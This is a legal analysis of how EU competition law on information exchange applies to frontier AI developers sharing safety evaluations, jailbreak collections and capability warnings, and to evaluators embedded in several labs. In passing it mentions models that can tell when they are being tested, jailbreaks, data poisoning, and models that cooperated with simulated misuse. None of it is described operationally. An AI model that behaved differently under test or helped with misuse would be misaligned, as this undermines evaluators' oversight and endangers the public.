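The Commission had no earlier case of this kind, so it told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were harmless, according to a copy of its press release on the website of EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter of the same day from the head of its competition department, lists eight areas that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's view and is not a Commission decision.

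| What the carmakers did together | The department's reasons |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company added the data for its own models, and the platform did not appear to make SCR less effective. |
| Concentrated joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies for removing NOx. |
| Standardised the filler neck of the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved costs. |
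| Wrote specifications for parts of SCR systems | These set minimum requirements, and each company could demand more. |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one product for all the cars. |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill in time | Customers did not seem to choose a car by its warnings, and similar ones help people who change cars. |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | They needed one to sell the cars. They could share the data for estimating demand only in anonymised and aggregated form. |
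| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | They only sought to influence legislation, and must not use the position to coordinate on the market. |

In a close parallel to the dosing software, AI developers could jointly write a program that tests whether a model can break into a computer network. Each would then run it on its own models and keep the scores private. They could also agree on a minimum number of attempts to give a model when testing whether it will help with biological weapons, provided that each remains free to test more severely. In both cases, they would share a method or a minimum standard without disclosing anything about a particular product.

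The department's reasons also show what could put such a project at risk. The software platform was harmless partly because each carmaker handled the data for its own models. If developers built a shared testing program that automatically displayed every company's latest scores to the others, they would lose that argument. And if they assured each other that nobody would test more than their minimum standard required, they would come close to the conduct that the Commission punished.

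The Commission had also investigated talks about particle filters for petrol cars but dropped that part for lack of sufficient evidence, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog explains. This is less reassuring than the letter because the Commission did not conclude that such talks were lawful.

### Trucks and the timing of cleaner engines

*Trucks* (AT.39824) is the closest case on when a company will introduce a new technology. In July 2016 the Commission fined DAF, Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault a total of about €2.93 billion. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. Scania refused to settle, and the Commission fined it €880,523,000 in 2017, according to Just Auto's *Scania fined EUR880m over antitrust cartel*.

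The European Commission (2016) announced that for 14 years the companies had discussed list price increases, the timing of new emission technologies, and how much of the cost of those technologies to pass on to customers. Trucks needed these technologies to meet successive European standards, Euro III to Euro VI. New trucks must comply with each standard from a set date, but a manufacturer may sell compliant trucks earlier. If it does, it can win customers who want cleaner vehicles, and its rivals may have to follow sooner than they would like.

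According to The Mover's *Summary of European Commission Settlement Decision in Truck Cartel Case* (2017), the truck makers agreed not to introduce Euro III models until they had to, and agreed on a range for the extra charge. At a session in 2005, they exchanged information on the additional cost of meeting Euro IV. Vestager said in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel* (2017) that enforcement should ensure that customers are offered environmentally friendly technologies as soon as they are available. On that view, a company that agrees to delay them harms competition even if it breaks no environmental law.

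AI developers face a comparable choice about safeguards. A filter that blocks detailed questions about viruses makes misuse harder but also annoys biologists with legitimate questions, so a developer may not want to be the first to install one. If two developers agree that neither will do so until the law requires it, they are doing much the same as the truck makers. *Trucks* is a less direct precedent if one developer merely tells the other that its filter will be ready in June, because the other learns something about the timing of a rival's product change but neither has agreed to delay.

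Unlike *Car Emissions*, *Trucks* has been reviewed by the courts, because Scania challenged its fine. The General Court of the European Union rejected the challenge in its *Judgment of the General Court* (2022), and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeal in *Case C-251/22 P* (2024). Both judgments concerned a single and continuous infringement that included prices and the passing on of costs. Timing mattered to the truck makers partly because it determined when they could start to charge more. The judgments therefore don't settle whether an exchange about timing alone would have been a restriction by object.

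### End-of-life vehicles and what customers may know

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European association, ACEA, about €458 million in total over the recycling of old cars. All the companies admitted their involvement and settled, and Mercedes-Benz avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel, according to Recycling Magazine's *Commission fines car manufacturers over end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel*.

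The companies had agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle scrapped cars, and had exchanged sensitive information about their individual contracts with those firms. They had also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered or reused, or how much recycled material a new car contained. The Commission considered that this discouraged buyers from taking recycling into account and so reduced the pressure on carmakers to do more than the law required.

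The agreement on advertising concerned what the carmakers would not tell customers, so it offers little guidance on a private exchange of test results between rivals. The information that the carmakers did share was about their contracts with dismantlers, which is ordinary commercial data. The agreement is mainly relevant to what AI developers publish. They usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. If several developers agreed to leave out how often users had bypassed the safeguards, so that nobody could rank their products, they would, like the carmakers, be suppressing a comparison that could push each of them to do better.

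An agreement to withhold details of how a model had helped to make a pathogen would be easier to defend, because publishing those details would be dangerous and customers hardly need them to choose between products. But the developers would have to limit the agreement to those details and let each company decide for itself whether to publish its score.

### From exhaust cleaning to AI safety

These decisions make it hard for AI developers to argue that their evaluation results are merely technical. The carmakers in *Car Emissions* also discussed engineering rather than prices. Firms compete on quality and innovation, and a dangerous-capability evaluation often measures an ability that customers want. A model that can break into a company's network can also help that company find its own weaknesses, so its score is relevant to both its risks and its commercial value.

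Regulation also gave the carmakers a good reason to meet. They had to satisfy the same emission limits, needed the same liquid at filling stations, and could legitimately discuss what future laws should contain. But each company already knew the minimum its rivals had to achieve, and by when, so much of the remaining uncertainty was about who would do more or do it sooner. AI developers also have regulatory and voluntary safety standards to discuss, but these are much less precise than a limit on grams of NOx per kilometre. Each developer therefore has more to decide for itself, and discussing how to comply may reveal more about its product.

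The analogy with the carmakers is weakest for warnings about dangerous abilities, the exchanges that matter most to safety researchers. The carmakers reassured each other that they would do no better than the law required, whereas an AI developer that gives a rival such a warning usually hopes the rival will do more. The Commission's 2023 guidelines support this distinction. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*, one of the guidelines' examples of a restriction by object is an agreement to limit technological development to the legal minimum instead of cooperating on more ambitious goals. That wording suggests the Commission would look more favourably on firms that cooperate to exceed the minimum, though a good purpose does not by itself make an exchange lawful.

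An exchange of information can also reduce the pressure to do more, even when nobody intends it to. For example, a developer might be working on an expensive safeguard because it fears that a rival's next model will be noticeably safer. If it learns on a well-meant safety call that the rival plans no such improvement, it may drop the safeguard to save money. The carmakers were similarly reassured by knowing each other's tank sizes.

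In all three cases, more competition would also have served the public interest, through cleaner exhaust, earlier introduction of cleaner trucks and better information on recycling. With AI, the two may conflict. A warning that leads a rival to hold back a model for three months may protect the public but deprive customers of a better product. The Commission did not have to choose between competition and the public interest in any of these decisions, so they are a poor guide to how it would choose.

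A tank size is also a design decision, and customers will get that size unless the engineers change the design, whereas a test score leaves the developer's decision open. Planned safeguards are therefore probably the AI information most similar to the carmakers' data. A developer that tells a rival "our next model will refuse all detailed virology questions from free users" discloses a future product characteristic quite directly.

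## What the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines add

The European Commission drew on *Car Emissions*, among other cases, when it rewrote its general advice on information exchange. That advice is Chapter 6 of its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (the Horizontal Guidelines), which appeared in the Official Journal (C 259) on 21 July 2023 and replaced a 2011 version. Chapter 6 applies to every industry and does not mention AI safety tests, but it is the closest thing to official instructions that a developer can consult before sharing a result.

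The guidelines bind the Commission in practice but not the courts, so a national judge could find an infringement where the Commission would not have brought a case. The chapter is also older than *Banco BPN*, and its test for restrictions by object looks slightly milder. The Commission asks whether an exchange is capable of "removing uncertainty" about the firms' conduct. In its June 2026 note to the OECD, which takes the judgment into account, the European Union refers to exchanges that "reduce or remove" uncertainty. A rival can seldom work out from a test score exactly when a product will launch, but it can often narrow the range of likely dates, so it is safer for a developer to assume that the later wording applies.

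The Commission considers the information itself, how firms exchange it, and the market in which they compete, without giving these factors fixed weights.

### The six types in paragraph 414

Paragraph 385 gives examples of potentially sensitive information, including costs, capacity, market shares, customers and plans to enter or leave a market. Incorrect information can count too, since it may still influence the recipient. A developer therefore can't avoid the rule just by arguing that dangerous-capability evaluations are unreliable.

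In paragraph 414, the European Commission lists six types of information whose exchange counted as a restriction by object in individual cases. The AI counterparts in the table are analogies that neither the Commission nor a court has drawn.

| Information about a firm | Authority the Commission cites | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Current prices and future pricing intentions | *Infineon*, paragraph 96; *Philips*, paragraphs 134–136 | Prices of subscriptions and model access |
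| Current and future production capacity | *Infineon*, paragraphs 85 and 96; *Philips*, paragraph 104 | Compute plans |
| Current or future commercial strategy | *Infineon*, paragraphs 70 and 98 | Launch plans, target customers |
| Forecasts of current and future demand | *Samsung SDI*, paragraph 51 | Expected use of AI models |
| Forecasts of future sales | *Infineon*, paragraph 96 | Expected subscriptions |
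| Future product characteristics relevant for consumers | *Car Emissions*, recitals 84, 107 and 124–126 | Abilities and safeguards of an unreleased model |

The first five types rest on General Court judgments, but the last, which is closest to a test result, rests only on a Commission settlement decision.

The words "relevant for consumers" could also help developers. A hacking score is plainly relevant to customers, but lawful customers don't want a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, so a developer could argue that a score for this ability falls outside the list. The argument is weaker if the score also reflects general skill at biology, or if a high score would lead to restrictions that customers notice. The European Union's note omits "relevant for consumers" when it summarises the list, probably for brevity.

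The law firm VBB inferred in *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) that the Commission will not condemn every exchange of a type the Guidelines list, since each depends on its circumstances. But it saw substantial uncertainty about current and recent data, and most evaluation results are current or recent.

### Paragraph 386 and technical safety matters

Paragraph 386 is the best support in the guidelines for sharing safety data. In it, the European Commission lists information that is generally not commercially sensitive, such as the state of an industry and questions of public policy or regulation. The list includes "non-confidential technical issues relevant to the industry in general", with standards and "health and safety matters" as examples. It also includes "non-strategic educational, technical or scientific data that results in consumer benefits". Much AI safety research fits these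 descriptions, because it is technical, concerns every developer and protects users.

However, most unpublished test results don't fit the first description. A score for an unreleased model is confidential, and it describes one company's product rather than an issue for the whole industry. The wording on scientific data doesn't require the data to be public, but it excludes strategic data, so the question is again what a rival could infer. Health and safety is only an example of a general technical issue, so mentioning it doesn't exempt everything with a safety purpose.

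The Commission's guidance is most precise about equipment. Firms can normally discuss whether a particular machine is suitable, but not one company's plans to adopt it. By analogy, two developers could discuss a flaw in a commercial testing tool, but not whether one of them will postpone a launch to replace the tool.

Four remarks about the same safety problem show how far the paragraph goes:

- *"Models can often tell when they are in a test, so a good score may mean little."* This is a general technical issue, and paragraph 386 covers it.
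- *"This wording gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a virus."* If nobody has published the wording, the developer has to rely on the phrase about scientific data. It probably can, because the remark reveals little about any company's plans.
- *"It worked on our current model 40 times in 100 before we fixed it."* This concerns one company's product. Whether it is sensitive depends on its age and on what else the listener knows.
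- *"It still works on the model we are training now."* Paragraph 386 gives no real support for this remark.

The list in paragraph 386 is not exhaustive, so information outside it is not automatically sensitive. An authority would still have to show that the information could reduce uncertainty about the company's conduct. The European Union's 2026 note summarises the point about technical issues without the word "non-confidential", but it also calls commercially sensitive information "an open-ended category", so the omission gives companies little protection.

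In a more helpful worked example from the Commission, a brand owner finds someone selling counterfeits on a social media platform and asks platforms to pass the seller's name, address and IP address on to others. The Commission sees no restriction by object, given the aim of the exchange, and considers the information unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It wants the platforms to share any sensitive details only where necessary and to keep a record. AI developers who warned each other about a user seeking instructions for a nerve agent would be doing almost the same thing. In both cases, as with the Spanish register of borrowers, the information is about outsiders rather than the companies' own plans.

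### Averages and raw data

Information is less sensitive if the recipient can't tell which company it came from, so developers might ask a consultant to collect their scores and return only an average. With few participants, though, the average can reveal individual scores. Suppose three developers take part, and the average score on a hacking test is 50%. A developer that scored 40% knows that the other two scores add up to 110. If one of those companies has already published its score of 45%, the other must have scored 65%.

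The Commission warns that in a very tight and stable oligopoly even anonymous data can help firms collude. Firms that have secretly agreed on a price may be able to enforce the agreement just by learning that one of them has undercut it. An anonymous message that "one participant's model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons" is less worrying if the developers have no such agreement to enforce. The message would give the others a reason to test their own models, though in a group of three each recipient could narrow the sender down to two developers.

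The Commission considers that raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, particularly if each firm processes it in its own way. The opposite may be true for AI evaluations. A skilled reader can learn how a model plans and where it fails from a complete record of its attempts to break into a network, but not from a single percentage score.

The Commission also gives an example in which producers of essential medicines want to relieve shortages by pooling data on demand, stocks and capacity. Although capacity is on the list in paragraph 414, the Commission would not in principle treat this exchange as a restriction by object and would instead examine its effects. It suggests that a consultant receive the figures and return only aggregated data, that every producer have access, and that the exchange stop once the shortage is no longer urgent. AI developers could copy these arrangements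 in an emergency. However, the medicine producers want to increase supply, while a warning about a dangerous model may lead a developer to reduce or delay it, so the Commission might view the warning's purpose less favourably.

### When a test result becomes historical

Old information is usually harmless because it no longer indicates what a company will do. The European Commission sets no fixed age at which data become historical, but they can count as historical if their age is several times the average length of a pricing cycle or contract in the industry. In past cases, including one about British tractors, the Commission treated company-specific data as historical after one year. But in *Sony* (2019), the General Court found that competitors could still use past auction results to monitor each other and prepare for future contracts.

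AI subscriptions have no obvious pricing cycle, so the interval between major releases is a better measure of when a result becomes historical. Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint in January, releases the model in March, and replaces it in July and again in November. In January the result is clearly current. From March, rivals can buy access and run many of the tests themselves, though they can't reproduce results the developer obtained with the safeguards switched off. By November the model is two generations old, and rivals can infer little about the next launch from its score. On this schedule, a result would become historical after roughly nine to twelve months, and faster releases would shorten that period.

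A series of old results can remain sensitive for longer than a single result. If three successive models scored 20%, 35% and 50%, a rival might guess that the next will score about 65%. A result also stays sensitive for longer if the developer has postponed the model but still intends to release it.

In one of the Commission's examples, competitors who expect stricter environmental rules meet to prepare a common position for lawmakers, and they exchange data on their existing products. The exchange is lawful as long as the data are historical and do not reveal the companies' intended strategies. If they go on to exchange data on products in development, they risk influencing each other's conduct. AI developers advising on a new law could likewise compare how often users bypassed the safeguards of last year's models, but should leave out the models they are training.

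Sharing only older results does little to help with urgent warnings. In the example above, the warning would be most useful to a rival in January, when the result is most sensitive.

### Private calls and regular meetings

Information that a company has published for legitimate reasons is usually not sensitive if all competitors and customers can easily get it. Two developers may therefore discuss the results in a published system card. A private conversation can still be unlawful if it adds detail, takes place more often than the company publishes, or includes comments that suggest a joint response. The European Commission also rejects the argument that a company may share something privately because it has published similar information before. A developer that always publishes its scores at launch can't use that practice to justify sending the next set to a rival a month early. Public announcements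 can also be unlawful signals, which matters most for launch dates.

The exchange need not be mutual. But an email alone does not prove that its recipients knew what was in it, and a company can show that nobody opened it. If a researcher emails test results to a friend at a competing developer, the friend's employer may therefore have a defence that it would not have if the researcher had shared the results by telephone.

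Whether competitors exchange information too often depends on how quickly firms in their industry make decisions. A quarterly exchange is infrequent among petrol stations, which may change their prices several times a day, but not among firms that change theirs only a few times a year. AI developers that release three or four major models a year could discuss every launch in quarterly calls.

The Commission recommends precautions such as checking the agenda beforehand, bringing a competition lawyer and circulating minutes quickly. It also suggests a "clean team", a small group of employees who handle the sensitive information under strict confidentiality and take no part in commercial operations. VBB objected that almost any job can count as commercial, and that the concern should be people who make strategic decisions. On VBB's view, safety researchers with no say over releases could receive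 a rival's results. If those results contained a warning, the researchers could run extra tests without explaining why, but they could hardly persuade management to postpone a launch without giving a reason.

### A concentrated market that changes quickly

The European Commission considers it easier for firms to reach and maintain a common understanding if there are few of them, barriers to entry are high, the firms and their products are similar, and supply and demand are stable. Frontier AI, the development of the strongest models, meets some of these conditions.

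The AI market is concentrated. A few companies lead it, and a newcomer needs enormous numbers of chips and scarce researchers. The leading companies can follow each other's releases, so they would notice immediately if one launched a model sooner than expected.

However, rapid growth and frequent changes of market leader make tacit collusion between AI developers harder to sustain. Suppose two developers have tacitly settled into releasing one major model a year, and one of them makes a breakthrough after six months. It could win many of the other's customers by launching at once, and the other may be unable to retaliate because it has no comparable model ready. Both know this, so neither can rely on the other to wait. In the Commission's view, firms in an unstable market may have to exchange information more often to affect competition, so an isolated warning is easier to defend than a monthly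 call.

The companies also differ in their products and sources of income, which makes coordination harder. But their safety frameworks are more alike, and similar capability thresholds could give them a simple point to align on.

The Commission considers further exchanges of information more harmful in a market that is already transparent, because they remove what little uncertainty remains. AI developers already publish so much that most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the next model and its release date.

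Market concentration probably matters more than market instability when the information concerns an imminent launch. A developer that learns from one call that its rival won't be ready for two months can postpone its own release, or drop a planned price cut, without any lasting understanding with the rival. *T-Mobile* likewise concerned a single meeting about one change. Instability is a better defence in a case about effects, or against an allegation that developers have coordinated for years.

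### Insurance Ireland and the firms left out

An exchange can also put competitors who take no part in it at a serious disadvantage, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. This may happen if the information is important for competing and the participants cover much of the market.

The Commission's main recent example is Insurance Link, a claims database that the trade association Insurance Ireland ran for its members. Insurers could use it to check whether a customer had a suspicious claims history. According to the European Union, the participants accounted for 98% of the Irish motor insurance market. Herbert Smith Freehills' *The next step in the battle for data* explains that the Commission did not object to the sharing itself and thought it probably benefited consumers.

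The European Commission objected to the conditions of access to Insurance Ireland's database. Insurance Ireland had tied access to membership since at least 2009, according to the Commission's *Komunikat Komisji opublikowany na podstawie art. 27 ust. 4 rozporządzenia Rady* (2022), the Polish version of an official notice. It had at times excluded some insurers based in other member states, and some companies that could see the database could not request further details through it. Some companies waited several years for access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sends statement of objections to Insurance Ireland for restricting access*. The Commission's preliminary view was that these restrictions raised outsiders' costs, worsened their service and prices, and made it harder to enter the market.

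Insurance Ireland disagreed but offered to change its rules, and in June 2022 the Commission made the changes binding for ten years. Access no longer depends on membership, an independent officer handles applications, and fees reflect costs and use, according to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust*. The association stressed that it had admitted no infringement and that the Commission had found none, as The Irish Times' *EU accepts Insurance Ireland commitments to close cartel investigation* (2022) reported. The case therefore shows what concerns the Commission and what changes satisfy it, but it did not establish that the old rules were unlawful.

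AI developers could create a similar problem by sharing information with too few of their competitors. Suppose the four largest companies pool every new technique for bypassing safeguards. A smaller developer outside the pool may learn of a technique only when somebody uses it on its model, and business customers may conclude that the large companies are safer. The pool's organisers could reduce this risk by admitting any developer that meets published, objective criteria.

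The organisers of an AI pool could set conditions for admission. Insurance Ireland's *InsuranceLink Terms of Access Agreement* (2022) requires users to contribute their own claims data, use the database only to combat fraud and check customers' information, and accept audits. An AI pool could similarly require members to contribute techniques, use the material only for safety and protect it from theft. Strict security requirements might exclude small start-ups, so the organisers should be able to justify each one.

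Wider access does not solve the problem of collusion. If the pool also contained scores for unreleased models, every new member would be another rival that learned them, so it would be better to remove the scores. Wider access also makes leaks more likely, and some bypass techniques are dangerous in themselves. *Insurance Ireland* offers little guidance on weighing that danger against fair access, because the case concerned insurance claims records, which could not help anyone build a weapon if they leaked.

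## What AI developers exchange, directly and through third parties

Six developers already run a pool of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

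- *Vulnerabilities*: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data from which a model learns).
- *Threats*: attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who may be behind an attack and how it works.
- *Capabilities of concern*: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, broadly those that dangerous-capability evaluations test for.

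The Forum has not published a list of excluded information. Prices, compute plans and release dates don't fit any of the three categories, so members have no reason under the agreement to exchange them. A researcher could still accidentally disclose a release date, for example by writing that a dangerous ability "only appears in the model we're launching in spring".

Information about threats mostly concerns outsiders, like the Spanish register of borrowers, and so does much of the information about jailbreaks. Information about capabilities of concern is more delicate because it concerns the members' own models. A member might report that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, which would describe a future product, or it might share only a method of testing for that ability. The Forum does not disclose which of these its members do, or whether the models are already on sale. The definition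 in its announcement, repeated in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, is limited to abilities that could cause large-scale harm, although the announcement also uses the phrase "capability advances", which could cover a rival's progress in general.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had shared information in all three categories by February 2026. Its examples include security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models respond to dual-use prompts (questions with both legitimate and harmful uses). These examples reveal little about any member's next launch, but the Forum chose them itself, and Felstead (2025) had noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*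 that few details of the mechanism were public.

Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes related to safety and security, such as improving evaluations and safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This restriction could help a member show that it did not use a rival's information commercially. But one of the nine purposes is to inform internal policies and governance frameworks, which could well include a developer's rules on when to release a model. A member that postponed a launch after a warning might therefore comply with the agreement while changing its conduct on the market. Under *Banco BPN*, information can also be strategic whatever the recipient does with it.

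The same brief says that a developer could, for example, tell a government agency about a novel capability or preliminary findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Sharing this information with a rival would be much more sensitive, because an agency does not compete with developers. The choice of an agency for this example is weak evidence that members regard early findings as unsuitable to share with each other.

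The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but no known European Commission decision confirms this. Restricting access to six members also raises the concern about excluded competitors that the Commission had in *Insurance Ireland*. The Forum planned to start sharing with other frontier developers, which would weaken this concern.

### Tests of each other's models

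In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. All six models were already on sale, so either company could have run many of the tests without the other's help. However, each company temporarily gave the other access with some of the external safeguards relaxed, which an ordinary customer could not have obtained.

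Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings on 27 August 2025. Anthropic reported, for instance, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

This exchange of test results carried about as little legal risk as such an exchange can. The findings described how existing products behaved, and competitors and customers could all read them. They did not indicate how the companies would act in future, except that a company might be expected to correct a weakness its rival had just made public.

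Any risk would have come from the conversations around the tests. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, on 7 August, after Anthropic had done its testing and before either company published its results. If an OpenAI researcher had said in July that the next model would no longer have a particular weakness, Anthropic would have learned a future product characteristic a few weeks before the public did. It is unknown whether the researchers discussed models still in development.

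### The talks of September 2026

Much less is known about the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, revealed them at a briefing in Washington on 15 September 2026 and cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report. He did not disclose what information the companies had exchanged, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the information concerned released or unreleased models, or whether it indicated any company's future conduct.

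The question arises partly because of the timing. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. Discussions of "AI safety" could cover how fast each company intended to go, which is almost by definition future conduct, or how to test models for deception, which need not reveal any plans. The companies also differ on whether they need legal protection. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver, whereas Amodei had asked the US government to enable such cooperation.

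The complaint that subscribers filed in California that month relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint is therefore not evidence of what the companies told each other privately, although the court could later order them to hand over documents.

### Liability when a third party carries the information

Developers can also exchange information through a third party without speaking to each other. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke exchange, with the third party as the hub and the rivals as the spokes. The Frontier Model Forum is technically a hub, but its members know that whatever they submit will reach their competitors, so the law treats them much as if they had spoken directly. Cases are harder when one of the companies may not know what the third party is doing. The Court of Justice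 has dealt with the sender, the receiver and the intermediary in separate judgments, and knowledge was crucial in each.

*VM Remonts* (2016) deals with the sender. Three companies bid to supply food to schools in the Latvian city of Jūrmala. One of them hired a firm to help with its bid, and that firm's subcontractor used the draft, without telling the bidder, to write the bids of the other two. Each came out 5% cheaper than the one before. The Court held that a company answers for what an independent service provider does with its information only in one of three situations:

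- the provider was in fact acting under the company's direction or control;
- the company knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them;
- the company could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

Giving confidential information to a contractor is therefore not in itself an infringement, even if the contractor passes it on. But the third situation covers companies that avoid finding out whether the contractor will do so. A developer that gives its results to an evaluator known for disclosing confidential information cannot claim that it did not expect the disclosure.

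The main authority on the receiver's liability is *Eturas*, which concerned a cap on travel agencies' discounts. The administrator of a Lithuanian booking system had announced the cap in a message sent through the system. The Court held that an agency could be liable only if it knew of the message. Sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it, but a court could infer this from other evidence. An agency that knew about the cap could distance itself by objecting clearly to the administrator alone, because it couldn't tell who else had received the message. Likewise, a developer that hears a rival's score from an evaluator could object to the evaluator in writing, without having to contact the rival.

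An intermediary can be liable under Article 101 even if it doesn't compete with the companies it serves. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for producers of heat stabilisers (chemicals that go into plastics), collected their sales data and offered to mediate between them. It argued that Article 101 did not apply to it because it sold no stabilisers. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court disagreed and upheld fines of €348,000 in total, because the consultancy had contributed actively to the cartel and knew exactly what the producers wanted to achieve.

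The Commission has to prove that knowledge, as *ICAP* (2017) shows. It had fined a London broker for helping banks manipulate interest rates used in yen derivatives. The General Court upheld parts of the decision but rejected the finding on one infringement because the Commission had not shown that the broker knew, or should have known, that a second bank was involved. A trader's request to influence a rate could have served that trader's bank alone. The General Court also annulled the fines because the Commission had not explained how it calculated them, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2019.

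### Evaluators inside several developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is the most obvious hub. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about the models' capabilities and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. For a time, METR therefore held information about four competitors that they could not safely have shared with each other.

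Since then, evaluators have started working in developers' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work on Anthropic's premises and use its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports.

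Anthropic justified the arrangement partly by saying that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". A developer that describes its compute information this way would find it awkward to argue later that sharing it with a rival was harmless, even though Anthropic was not applying the test from *Banco BPN*.

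METR's first major report under these conditions, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

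OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its protocol also includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Both precautions are particularly useful if an assessor works for several competitors.

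Two of the assessors have described the terms they work under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results for internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

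This access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concluded that it fell short of the promise. For competition law, however, narrow access is an advantage because assessors can't pass on information they haven't seen.

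The terms also give outside evaluators more freedom than some of them had before. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. Greater independence also helps the developer legally. Under *VM Remonts*, a company is responsible for a service provider it directs or controls, much as it is for its own staff. METR's employees may work at Anthropic's desks, but Anthropic cannot veto their reports, which would make it easier for Anthropic to show that they act independently.

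Being a charity probably does not exempt an evaluator from Article 101, even if, like Transluce, it accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work. Hua and Belfield pointed out that a non-profit is an undertaking if private firms provide the same service. One such firm is the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator.

### What would have to reach a rival

An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is a cartel organiser only if someone passes sensitive information on and the companies at both ends know enough about it. Suppose an evaluator works first at developer A and then at its rival, developer B. In January it finds that A's unreleased model can carry out a complete network intrusion, which is above the capability threshold in A's safety framework. The table gives the probable outcome of five ways the evaluator's experience might reach B. No court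 has considered any of them, so the outcomes are inferences from the four cases.

| What reaches B | Who knows | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A harder hacking test, which the evaluator designed after its work at A | Everyone | No infringement, because B learns a method and nothing about A's plans. |
| A's result, from an evaluator who breaks a promise of confidentiality | The evaluator and B | A is not liable unless it could reasonably have foreseen the leak. |
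| A's result, which A asked the evaluator to pass on | Everyone | All three are at risk if the result is strategic. |
| A's result, from an evaluator who has already told A about B's results | Everyone, though nobody has agreed to anything | All three are at risk, because A could have foreseen that its own results would travel the other way. |
| A's result, in a report that anyone can read | The public | Usually no infringement, unless the publication serves as a signal to rivals. |

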